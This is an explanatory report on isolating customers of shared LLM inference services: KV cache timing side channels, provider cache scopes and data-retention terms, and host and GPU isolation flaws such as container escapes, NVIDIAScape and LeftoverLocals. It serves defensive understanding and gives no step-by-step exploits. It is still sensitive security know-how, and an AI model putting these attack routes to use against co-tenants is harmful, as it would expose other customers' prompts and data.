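# Tenant isolation and security standards for cloud-hosted AI inference

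## How a shared inference service works and what it means to isolate tenants

Most organisations that use a large language model send text, called a prompt, over the internet to a provider, which runs a trained model on it and returns the output. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. It needs graphics processors (GPUs) that are expensive to buy and nearly as expensive to leave idle, so providers run requests from many customers on the same machines, and often in the same running program at the same time. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, treats this sharing as one of the differences between language model services and earlier machine-learning services.

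A tenant is a customer, or a separately administered part of one. Tenants that share a machine, process or network are co-tenants, and the company that runs the service is the operator. Tenant isolation means that one tenant cannot read, alter, infer or seriously slow what another tenant does. How hard this is depends on what the tenants share, which we can find out by following a single request through the system.

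### The path of a request

Commercial providers publish little about how their serving systems work internally, but the open-source project llm-d, which runs models on clusters of servers, documents its own system in detail. According to llm-d's *Architecture*, a proxy accepts each request, an "endpoint picker" chooses a server for it, and a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang schedules the work and runs the model on GPUs.

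The request arrives with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. A gateway checks the key, applies rate limits and counts tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the bill. It also attaches a label with the tenant's name. llm-d's *Flow Control* warns operators to strip any such label from incoming requests and have a trusted gateway write a new one from the API key, because customers who could choose their own label could impersonate someone else or claim a higher priority. In *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing*, from the software company Red Hat, the gateway adds the label automatically as soon as it has authenticated the caller. Tenants share the gateway process and its counters. Any later component can treat tenants differently only if it uses this label.

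If the servers are busy, the request waits. With flow control switched on, llm-d keeps a separate queue for each tenant at each priority level and can take one request from each queue in turn. Requests without a label share a common queue. One process holds all the queues in memory. To keep the service available if that process crashes, llm-d's default configuration lets the proxy send requests straight to the model servers, with no queueing and no fairness between tenants.

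The service then chooses a server. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of traffic on a commercial inference platform, covering 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The platform's router first finds the few least busy servers, then chooses the one that probably already has most of the prompt in its cache. A router that works this way must continuously track every server's load and cache contents across all tenants.

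On the server, the engine adds the request to a batch, a group of requests that pass through the model together. Batching provides much of the economic case for sharing. A GPU has to read the entire model from memory to produce one token for one customer, and *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating inference workloads, explains that batching spreads that read over many requests. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Reading those 140 gigabytes once produces a single token for a lone request, or 32 tokens for a batch of 32 requests. Modern engines use continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves and a waiting one joins after any token step, so the mix of requests in a batch can change from one token to the next. Requests in the same batch share the engine's process and the GPU's memory and time. *Flow Control*, documentation from a related open-source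 project called Gateway API Inference Extension, notes that engines form these batches to maximise throughput, without regard to fairness between tenants.

Inference has two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token, then decode produces the rest one by one. For every token, the model computes intermediate results, known as keys and values, that all later tokens need, and the KV cache stores them. The traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied averaged roughly 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. For a request of that size, producing the last token without a KV cache would require computing fresh keys and values for some 6,200 earlier tokens, instead of just one. The cache also creates a confidentiality risk, because anyone who can read it may be able to reconstruct the prompt. Zhou and colleagues review a specific defence against this.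 The inference engine vLLM divides its cache memory into blocks and puts them all into one pool when it starts, according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*. Every request draws on that pool, so a block that held one tenant's data may hold another's a minute later.

Blocks keep their contents after a request ends, until the engine needs the space. With prefix caching, if a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the engine reuses the matching blocks and skips that part of the prefill. It only reuses whole blocks. In vLLM's example, a block holds four tokens, and a 14-token request shares its first ten tokens with an earlier request, so the engine reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the other six. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the time to first token, the delay before any output appears, for a mid-sized model with a more realistic shared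 prefix of 2,119 tokens. It was 149.6 milliseconds from scratch and 32.8 with the prefix in cache. By default, engines match on the text alone. vLLM offers an optional cache salt, a value mixed into the cache's lookup keys so that only requests with the same salt can share entries.

It is less clear how much of this saving depends on reuse between unrelated users. Zhou and colleagues write that separate caches for each tenant would give up the main benefit of prefix sharing. But Nixon and colleagues cite earlier work in which cache hits across users were rare and most reuse came from a user's own requests, as when each turn of a conversation repeats everything before it. That earlier work is limited evidence, since it covers only two hours of traffic to one model. In the year-long trace, 99% of reuse came within 15 minutes of the previous request, so an operator of such a platform could discard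 older entries and lose little of the benefit.

Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines, which is called disaggregated serving. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) explains that prefill is limited by computing power and decode by memory speed. When the two are mixed in a batch, a long prefill also delays everyone else's decoding. With disaggregated serving, one server might process a 50,000-token code file and send the resulting KV cache over the network to a second server, which writes the answer. The operator can then buy and size the two groups of servers separately. But tenants' intermediate data now crosses a network they share, and it may travel further. *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) describes caches that spill from GPU memory into the host's ordinary memory and on to storage that several servers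 can reach.

The proxy returns the output to the customer, usually piece by piece as the model writes it, and must send it over the right connection. The service keeps a log entry. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, each entry records the user, the model, the server, start and end times, token counts, the time to first token and, towards the end of the year, the number of tokens that came from the cache. The published trace contains no prompts, but a reader who could identify a user could still learn when that user worked, with which model and on how much text. Operators commonly keep such records for all tenants in one system, distinguished only by the tenant's label.

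### What a customer can buy

Sharing is cheap because of batching and because it reduces idle time. Red Hat's *llm-d flow control priority queuing for shared GPU inference* (2026) argues for a common pool because a team with its own GPUs has to buy enough for its busiest hour and pays for them in all the others. Together AI, which sells both dedicated and shared use, gives a rough break-even point in its guide *Choosing a deployment option*. With a dedicated GPU at $3 an hour and shared use at $1 per million tokens, the dedicated GPU becomes cheaper above about 72 million tokens a day. The average user in Nixon and colleagues' trace sent and received about 330,000.

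Most customers start with a shared endpoint. They pay per token, and the provider sends each request to whichever GPU has room. Together AI tells customers to expect the time to first token to be two to three times the average when its pool is busy.

Customers who need steadier service can buy reserved capacity, but the terms providers use for it are misleading. Microsoft's *Provisioned throughput* promises "dedicated" processing throughput, which the company holds for one deployment whether or not it is in use, but the customer buys units of processing capacity rather than machines. One version lets Microsoft route the traffic to data centres anywhere in the world, and customers can choose to let overflow run on a standard, shared deployment. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar product for its model service, Bedrock. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* calls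 it "prioritized compute capacity", and overflow goes to the shared tier automatically. In Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput*, the setting that selects capacity bought in advance is "dedicated". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its Priority Tier puts customers' requests ahead of others. That tier is now open only to organisations with an existing commitment.

A provider may well back such a reservation with fixed machines, but none of these definitions requires it to. Reserved capacity is a promise about speed, not separate hardware. Microsoft (2026) reflects this distinction in its description of the three ways to deploy a model on its Foundry platform, where it uses "dedicated GPU capacity" for Managed Compute but describes provisioned throughput as reserved throughput units.

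A dedicated deployment comes with separate GPUs. Together AI, for example, runs a copy of a model on GPUs reserved for one customer, who pays by the hour. That customer no longer shares a batch or KV cache with other tenants, but often still shares the gateway, the billing system and the logs. Finally, a customer can rent GPUs and run the serving engine itself. It then controls the cache settings and the logs, but may still share the host machine, the network and the provider's management systems. If it serves its own customers from those GPUs, it becomes an operator and has to isolate them from one another within its own engine.

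### Four things a co-tenant must not be able to do

The most obvious isolation failure is one tenant seeing another's prompts or outputs, whether in a response sent over the wrong connection, in memory that still holds old data, or in a log.

Customers rarely consider that a co-tenant could also change their answers. The engine finds each request's blocks in the common pool through a table, and it uses the same table entry to read and to write. *BlockJack* (2026) studies attacks that corrupt these entries and redirect one tenant's request to the wrong block. The victim might see only an odd answer, which the model sometimes gives even without an attack.

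A tenant can also infer protected information without reading it, through a side channel, which is an unintended signal such as timing. The attacker in Addagada's analysis is an ordinary paying customer with no access to GPU memory who sends prompts and times the replies. A fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent text with the same beginning. Access controls do not help much against this attack, because the attacker never directly accesses the other tenant's data.

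The remaining property is that no tenant may starve another of resources. Limits on the number of requests give weak protection because, according to llm-d, a single request with a very long prompt can use more resources than hundreds of short ones. According to AWS's *Scaling and throughput best practices*, one of Bedrock's two entry points relies on per-account quotas, while the other schedules and queues work to give each customer a fair share. Either can refuse requests under load. Some slowdown is expected on any shared machine, so this property needs a threshold, whereas "no reading" does not. It also overlaps with inference by side channel, because a delay that one tenant causes and another can measure carries information even when it is too small to noticeably affect service.

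### Co-tenants, operators and outsiders

Tenant isolation concerns one adversary, the co-tenant, who has a valid account and shares some part of the system. Customers often worry about other adversaries too. The operator's staff, or an intruder who has taken over the host system, can access the machine from beneath the tenants' software without relying on timing. An outsider has no account and may only be able to watch encrypted traffic. Zhou and colleagues class both the co-tenant who times replies and the outsider who watches the network as side-channel observers. It is better for buyers to treat the two separately, because the defences against them have almost nothing in common.

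The cache salt stops a co-tenant from finding another tenant's prompts by timing the prefix cache. It doesn't change which prompts an administrator can read in the server's memory or which packets someone on the network can see.

The main technical protection against the operator is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the host system and its administrators are meant to be unable to read. It is used with attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which device and software are running. Zhou and colleagues cite a measurement in which this protection slowed most language model queries by less than 7% on one recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs. But if two tenants' requests run in the same engine inside the same TEE, they still share a batch and perhaps a cache, as they would outside it. Designs that shut out staff by other means can have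 the same limitation. AWS says that Mantle, the engine behind Bedrock, gives its operators no technical means of reaching customer data, and AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* extends this claim to all models on the service. This "zero operator access" applies to AWS's employees and does not establish whether one customer can infer something about another.

Encryption in transit keeps outsiders from reading text on its way to and from the service, but it does not protect text inside the service, and outsiders can still infer some of the content. Weiss and colleagues, as summarised by Zhou and colleagues, found that assistants that stream one token per encrypted packet reveal the length of each token. From packet lengths alone, a model trained for the purpose reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Padding the packets would hide the lengths but would not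 affect what a co-tenant or an administrator could see.

Customers can do only part of this themselves. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences covering every kind of attack on hosted models, and customers or application developers can deploy 20 of them without the provider's help. None of those 20 uses cryptography or special hardware to protect data from the provider. Whoever runs the serving engine also controls the separation inside it.

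## What cloud providers promise their customers

Customers of a shared service cannot inspect the serving engine, so they must rely on what the operator tells them. The large providers publish a good deal about caching and storage, including who may read stored prompts, but much less about how the engine separates requests while it runs them.

A customer first needs to know which company handles its data, because that may not be the company that bills it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, Anthropic is the "data processor", the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for its own Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, the processor is AWS. A hospital that buys Claude through Microsoft therefore gets Anthropic's data terms, but it would get Amazon's if it bought Claude through Bedrock. Google Cloud sells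 both a version of Claude that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

### Bedrock's deployment accounts

Bedrock sells models from many developers, and a customer may trust AWS, but not a model's developer, with its prompts. AWS's *Data protection* describes how AWS keeps prompts from developers. An AWS account is a container for computing resources with its own access permissions. In each geographic Region where Bedrock is available, the Bedrock team owns and operates one "Model Deployment Account" per developer. After the developer delivers its model to AWS, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in that account. Customers' prompts go to this copy, not to the developer's servers. The developer has no access to the account, so it cannot see the prompts, the outputs or Bedrock's logs.

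This separates customers from developers but does little to separate customers from each other, because AWS creates the accounts per developer, not per customer. If two rival banks use Claude on Bedrock in the same Region, the same deployment account serves both. Anything that separates the banks must work inside that account, and AWS's description of the accounts does not cover it. The account also cannot stop AWS from passing prompts to the developer, which AWS's terms for one model allowed for part of 2026.

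### Who can reuse a cached prompt

Cache scope is the group of requests that can reuse each other's cached prefixes, and it determines who might detect whose prompts by timing replies. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* promises that different organisations never share caches, even if their prompts are identical. On the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic also separates caches by workspace, a subdivision that a customer can create for a team or project. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, Anthropic lists only separation by organisation.

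Google Cloud promises never to share cached content for its own Gemini models across projects, its basic unit for grouping resources. It makes the same promise for Claude, saying that caches are "unique to your Google Cloud project". This appears to contradict Anthropic, since one company can have many projects.

The two statements conflict only if "organisation" means the whole company. Anthropic normally uses the word for a customer account on its own platform, while Google identifies customers by project. If Google's service treats each project as a separate organisation, both statements are true, and Anthropic's "only" means that no workspaces divide the project further. Neither company confirms this reading. But Google processes the data for this version of Claude, and Anthropic refers customers to the cloud provider for data controls, so Google's statement is the better guide and the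 scope is the project. Some doubt remains because Google adds that its Claude service behaves as Anthropic's documentation describes. A customer that needs its own projects kept apart should get this confirmed in writing. On either reading, the cache is not shared between companies.

Bedrock has a similar ambiguity. A company can group its AWS accounts into an organisation, and Anthropic does not explain whether it means the account or the organisation.

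All of these scopes stop at the provider's direct customer. A software company that serves 500 law firms from one Google Cloud project puts all 500 into one cache scope. Google leaves the separation to such customers, advising them to "align cache boundaries with end-user permissions". On the Claude API, the software company could give each law firm a workspace. Anthropic's *Workspaces* gives a default limit of 1,000 per organisation, and the organisation's administrators can access all of them.

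### What zero data retention leaves out

Many business customers ask for zero data retention, a commitment not to store prompts and outputs after returning the response. Anthropic commits only to not storing them "at rest" (on disk or other durable storage), so the KV cache can stay in memory for a while. It grants zero data retention to individual organisations on request. For other API customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a general limit of 30 days, but the more recent *API and data retention* states that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models. Without a signed arrangement, it is safer to assume 30 days.

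Some features store data even under a zero-retention arrangement, because they cannot work otherwise. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The API does not block these features, so a customer's programmer can cause data to be stored with a single call. Anthropic may also keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them.

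Google Cloud customers who want zero data retention have to configure it through individual settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, which covers the platform formerly called Vertex AI, Gemini models cache inputs, outputs and derived data by default for up to 24 hours. On some newer models, Google moves the KV cache to durable storage when memory runs out. It encrypts this data, but customers cannot use their own keys. Because a KV cache can reveal the prompt, storing it comes close to storing the prompt itself. Customers can turn off durable caching, or all caching, for each project. Other features have no such setting. For example, customers who let Gemini consult Google Search cannot prevent Google from storing the resulting queries for up to three days.

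Google also monitors for abuse, under rules that vary by contract. The current rules, from November, are in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. If automated classifiers flag suspicious activity by a customer on the standard online terms, Google may log that customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. In July 2025, the limit was 30 days. As late as August 2026, customers could also apply for an exemption through a form, which the November rules no longer mention.

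The terms are lighter for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. Google Cloud does not log prompts by default for the open models it hosts. AWS exempts four of OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention rules that apply to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock.

### Models that require retention

The strictest exceptions apply to the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, for which Anthropic requires 30 days' retention on every platform, including other companies' clouds.

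Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company retains conversations because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and a system that discards each request immediately cannot detect the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, for instance when automated systems flag something, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The safety argument is reasonable, but the policy creates the store of prompts that zero-retention customers wanted to avoid.

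Bedrock turns these requirements into a setting. AWS's *Data retention* ranks four modes from strictest to most permissive:

- With `none`, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage and shares nothing with the developer.
- With `default`, the model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep data to detect abuse.
- With `aws_review`, AWS may also have its staff review the content, if the model's developer requires human review.
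- `provider_data_share` is a legacy mode that gives AWS permission to share content with the developer. AWS says it does not use this permission "today".

Each model has a minimum data retention mode. If a company sets its account to `none` and a programmer there calls Claude Fable 5, which requires `aws_review`, Bedrock returns an error without processing the prompt. If the company then sets one project to `aws_review`, Fable 5 works in that project, and AWS keeps its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8 permits `none`, so AWS retains nothing from it, even in that same project. An administrator can also restrict everyone in the company to `none`.

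These settings are easy to get wrong. They apply to one Region at a time, and a Region that nobody has configured uses each model's default. One of Bedrock's programming interfaces also has an option not to store a response. AWS warns that this option does not guarantee zero retention, because the company may still keep a copy for safety review that the customer cannot retrieve.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company retains all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 for automated analysis, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's models, except the four open-weight ones, it keeps only flagged traffic and analyses it automatically. AWS may also store and review images that its filters identify as apparent child sexual abuse material. Bedrock's "zero operator access" is explicitly subject to these exceptions. Unlike AWS, Google logs all prompts and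 responses for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families for up to 30 days.

### How the terms changed during 2026

In April 2026, AWS still called Bedrock's abuse detection "fully automated" and ruled out human review of inputs or outputs. On June 1 it revised its Service Terms to allow storage for up to 30 days, according to ConductAtlas, which compares versions of companies' terms.

Anthropic's retention policy for Covered Models took effect on June 9. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to select `provider_data_share`, which AWS said at the launch allowed it to retain their data and share it with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that inference data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock. The deployment accounts did not prevent this sharing, because customers were authorising AWS itself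 to send the prompts out. AWS has since introduced `aws_review`, which keeps the data and the review inside AWS. Customers who chose the older mode in June can still use Fable 5 without changing it, but they have given AWS a broader permission than it needs.

Google also changed its terms. The May 27 version of Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a contract that customers must accept before using certain powerful models, allowed Google to keep prompts and outputs for up to 60 days. Google Cloud cut this to 30 days on July 30. It is less clear who can see the data. Google Cloud's November rules require Fable 5 customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's monitoring tools run inside Google's cloud. The November rules do mention that model providers use automated tools to analyse logged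 data, but neither company explicitly says where Anthropic's tools run.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys they control.

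Anthropic announced something similar on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can keep in its own cloud storage. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review the content. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the product entered public beta in late November. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. On Bedrock, this interim arrangement runs only until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days.

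With customer-held storage, someone still retains the prompts, so it is not zero retention in the ordinary sense. It does help isolate tenants, because each customer's records are in that customer's own storage rather than in a shared store that the operator runs.

The table compares the main terms as of early December 2026. OpenAI's models appear under the two clouds that resell them.

| Provider | Cache scope | Retention by default | Retention for abuse monitoring | Human review | Dedicated option | Who can verify the promise |
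|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude: organisation | None for models that permit it, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to 30 days: all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models | AWS staff, for flagged Fable traffic | Reserved capacity, with no promise of separate hardware | Customer can test whether Bedrock blocks a model; only AWS can confirm what it stores |
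| Google Cloud, Gemini | Project | Cached data for up to 24 hours | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; Master Agreement customers exempt | Google staff, with the same exemption | Reserved capacity, with no promise of separate hardware | Customer can read its cache setting; only Google can confirm deletion |
| Google Cloud, partner and open models | Project | No prompt logging | Up to 30 days for all traffic to Claude Fable and Mythos and four GPT families | Google staff, for flagged prompts to those models | Depends on the model | Only Google |
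| Anthropic, Claude API | Workspace | Up to 30 days; none at rest under zero retention | 30 days for Covered Models; up to two years for flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Priority Tier, for existing customers only; no promise of separate hardware | Customer can compare cache use between workspaces; only Anthropic can confirm deletion |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude | Workspace | Anthropic's terms | 30 days for Covered Models | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Foundry sells dedicated GPUs as Managed Compute | As for the Claude API |

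### Four kinds of promise

Many of these promises are purely contractual. If Google failed to delete logs after 30 days as promised, or Anthropic stored prompts at rest after promising not to, the customer would have a legal claim but no way to detect the breach. An outside auditor may check some of this for a security certificate. Terms can also change quickly, as they did at AWS between April and June, though Google promises 30 days' notice before it applies its addendum to a generally available feature that the addendum did not previously cover.

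Providers enforce other promises through software. Bedrock, for example, refuses requests that would violate the customer's retention mode. The permissions on the deployment accounts and the separation of caches by project or workspace are also software controls. Anthropic makes both kinds of promise. Under zero data retention, its API accepts calls to features that store data, so the customer has to avoid them. Under its separate arrangement for US health data, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature.

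Customers can partly test software enforcement themselves. Anthropic reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache, so a customer can send the same long prompt from two of its workspaces and check that the second request reads nothing from the first workspace's cache. This test provides useful evidence, but the token count comes from the operator's own software, and the test covers only the customer's own workspaces.

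Dedicated hardware gives stronger separation, because a bug in an engine that serves only one customer cannot mix that customer's requests with another's. Together AI's dedicated deployments of open-weight models and Microsoft's Managed Compute provide dedicated hardware, but reserved capacity does not. Customers still have to trust the provider about which machine runs their requests.

Attestation would let a customer check the software before sending a prompt. Confidential inference products include it, but none of the retention or caching terms described above do. Customer-held storage is not a substitute, because a bank can inspect every record in its own storage and still be unable to tell from those records whether the operator has kept another copy.

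### What the providers leave unstated

None of these terms covers whether the provider's engine batches different customers' requests together. Because batching lowers the provider's costs, customers of any shared endpoint should assume that it does. Zero data retention would not prevent the engine from mixing up two requests, because this could happen in memory before either is stored.

Each provider also leaves its own gaps. AWS explains in detail how it keeps developers out of the deployment accounts, but not what separates two customers inside the same account. Google says it separates caches by project but does not describe the mechanism, which could be anything from physically separate caches to a project number included in the lookup key. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic distinguishes a version hosted on its own infrastructure from one hosted on Azure, but does not explain in its retention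 terms whether the two versions isolate customers differently. The features of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing that Axios describes concern what OpenAI stores and sees, and would not stop one customer from inferring something about another.

The terms are vaguest about clearing memory. Google deletes cached data within 24 hours. Anthropic keeps cache entries for at least five minutes, or an hour if the customer pays for longer caching. It then deletes them "promptly, though not immediately", and sets no upper limit. Neither company says whether deletion means overwriting the memory or only marking it as free for reuse.

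## Separation of hosts, GPUs and networks

A serving engine's own safeguards offer little protection if another customer can take over the computer it runs on or reach that computer through the network. Some companies that sell access to models rent their computers from GPU clouds, which specialise in renting out GPUs, and may share machines or networks there with other customers.

### Containers, virtual machines and bare metal

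A container packages a program with the files it needs. Containers on the same machine each have their own view of files, running programs and network connections, but they share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program that sets up containers, can give one container's user control of the machine and every other container on it. Security Magazine (2021) reported the first known case in which a user of a public cloud service could break out of their own environment and run code in other customers' environments. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the vulnerability in Microsoft's container service and named it Azurescape. An attacker could escape from a single container and then take control of a whole cluster of servers.

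Cloudflare Workers, which runs small programs for customers, separates tenants even less, putting code from many of them into one operating-system process. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes how researchers used this arrangement to obtain a login token. They exploited a side channel in the processor, which saves time by running instructions before it is known whether they are needed. The processor discards the unneeded results, but measurable traces remain in its cache. A shared serving engine also handles many tenants in one process, but this attack would be much harder there because customers send prompts and cannot run their own measuring code.

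A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor gives it a share of the host's processor and memory. An attacker who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine controls that virtual machine's kernel, but needs a second flaw to reach the host or its other customers.

CVE-2025-23266, which the security company Wiz named NVIDIAScape, is a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. Just before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full administrator rights. The helper accepted some settings from the container's own files, which the customer writes, so a customer could make it run their code with those rights. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8 by stopping such settings from reaching the helper.

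A year later, some GPU clouds were still running vulnerable versions, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an investigation by the research company SemiAnalysis. At multiple providers, the testers escaped from their container and gained full control of the virtual machine beneath it. Without the virtual machine, they would have controlled the physical server and any other customer's containers on it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine in these cases, so the result does not show how well it would have held. They did break out of virtual machines elsewhere in the same tests. They consider a virtual machine risky as the only barrier, though less risky than a container.

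Two flaws in the Linux kernel support that caution. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine and invited researchers to attack the system. One researcher, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai, found a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Each network packet sent from a customer's virtual machine could bring back about 32 bytes of the host's memory. He demonstrated the leak on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed a host and took control of one. Vercel says no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

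Yibelo's firm found no configuration mistake at Vercel. Almost every large cloud relies on the same layer of Linux, so careful administration by one provider would not have removed the flaw. Four months earlier, Antipov (2026) had reported in *Арендовал виртуалку* another Linux flaw, ITScape, which had gone unnoticed for two years and let someone who rented a virtual machine gain full control of its host.

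A customer who rents a bare-metal server gets the whole physical machine, with no hypervisor between them and the hardware, so no other tenant uses its processor, memory or GPUs at the same time. But the customer still shares the provider's network, storage and management systems, and another tenant may have used the same machine the week before. The customer also has administrator rights over the hardware, so the provider has to enforce separation elsewhere, usually in the network. Nanos and colleagues note that the leading AI laboratories take bare-metal clusters and generally give the GPU cloud's staff at most read-only access.

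### Dividing a GPU

Tenants on one host may also share a GPU. The simplest method is time-slicing, in which several programs take turns on the whole chip. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, gives each program its own range of memory addresses, so one program cannot directly read another's data. But time-slicing does not reserve memory for each tenant, so one tenant can use up memory that another needs. NVIDIA's documentation for its Kubernetes software warns that time-slicing provides neither memory isolation nor fault isolation, so one program's crash can stop the others.

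Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, instead divides the hardware of one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units, memory and path to that memory. A workload in one part therefore cannot use up another part's memory. An 80-gigabyte GPU can provide seven parts with about 10 gigabytes each, which is too little for the 140-gigabyte model described earlier. MIG is therefore useful for small models but not for the large ones that most customers of hosted services call.

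MIG's separation is also incomplete. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that MIG did not divide one cache, which helps the GPU translate memory addresses. On a commercial cloud, two programs in different parts of a GPU used this cache to pass data to each other at up to 31 kilobits per second. Both programs had to cooperate, so a stranger could not have used this method to read a prompt, but an attacker who had already placed a program in the victim's part could have used it to get data out.

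A provider can avoid both methods by assigning whole GPUs, as is normal for large models, which often need several at once. The remaining risk comes from the fast links between GPUs. AI servers commonly hold eight linked GPUs, which a provider may rent to different customers. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) showed that, on an older NVIDIA server, a program on one GPU could time its memory accesses across such a link and infer what was running on another. Renting the whole server to one customer removes this risk.

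None of these methods separates the customers of a shared endpoint whose requests run together in one engine.

### Leftover data and faults in GPU memory

When a program releases GPU memory, the old data stays there until something overwrites it. Overwriting all 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, would take roughly 24 milliseconds, because the GPU can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to or from its memory.

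Responsibility for clearing GPU memory depends on how the memory is reassigned. The driver should clear it when one program ends and another starts. When an entire GPU goes to a new customer, the provider has to reset the GPU and make sure that its memory is clear. Neither safeguard works inside a running serving engine, because the driver treats the engine's shared memory pool as belonging to a single program. The engine therefore has to handle leftover KV cache pages itself. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a case in which an engine exposed such pages to other requests.

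The best-known failure to clear GPU memory is LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear local memory, a small, fast workspace inside the GPU, between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left. On one AMD graphics card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the GPU ran a piece of work. This added up to about 181 megabytes for one query to a model with 7 billion parameters, enough for the researchers to reconstruct the model's answer. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so a customer who could only send prompts could not have exploited the flaw. Because NVIDIA's GPUs were also unaffected, the flaw was a danger mainly on personal devices and on clouds that time-sliced AMD GPUs.

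More recent work concerns Rowhammer, an effect in which reading the same memory cells very rapidly can flip bits stored in neighbouring cells. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites researchers at the University of Toronto who reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. An attacker who did this on a shared GPU could corrupt another tenant's answers without reading that tenant's data. The victim would probably notice such a large drop but could miss a subtler error.

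Osborne is right that no software patch can fix the memory chips themselves, but customers can defend against the attack by switching on error-correcting memory, as NVIDIA advised. This stores extra bits that are used to repair a single flipped bit. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that it slowed inference by up to 10% on the A6000, the workstation card that the Toronto team attacked. The team caused no flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. Their attack also depended on running their own program on the victim's GPU, which whole-GPU assignment prevents.

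### What SemiAnalysis found in GPU clouds

Few customers of a GPU cloud can check how well it separates them from other customers, so the tests SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026 are unusually useful. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and many more providers in less detail. They compared drivers, container software and device firmware with the oldest versions that had no known serious flaw, a check that SemiAnalysis has since published as a tool. They also examined networks, storage and monitoring from a customer's account, and interviewed providers and their customers. They looked only for flaws and configuration mistakes that were already public, some of them for more than three years.

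These methods were enough to uncover information about other tenants through several routes. Some providers had left open the management network, which administrators use to restart and reinstall servers remotely. Others had not separated customers on the ordinary network, or had storage servers that did not properly enforce access rights. The testers reported their findings to every provider involved, and each confirmed a fix or let the testers verify it.

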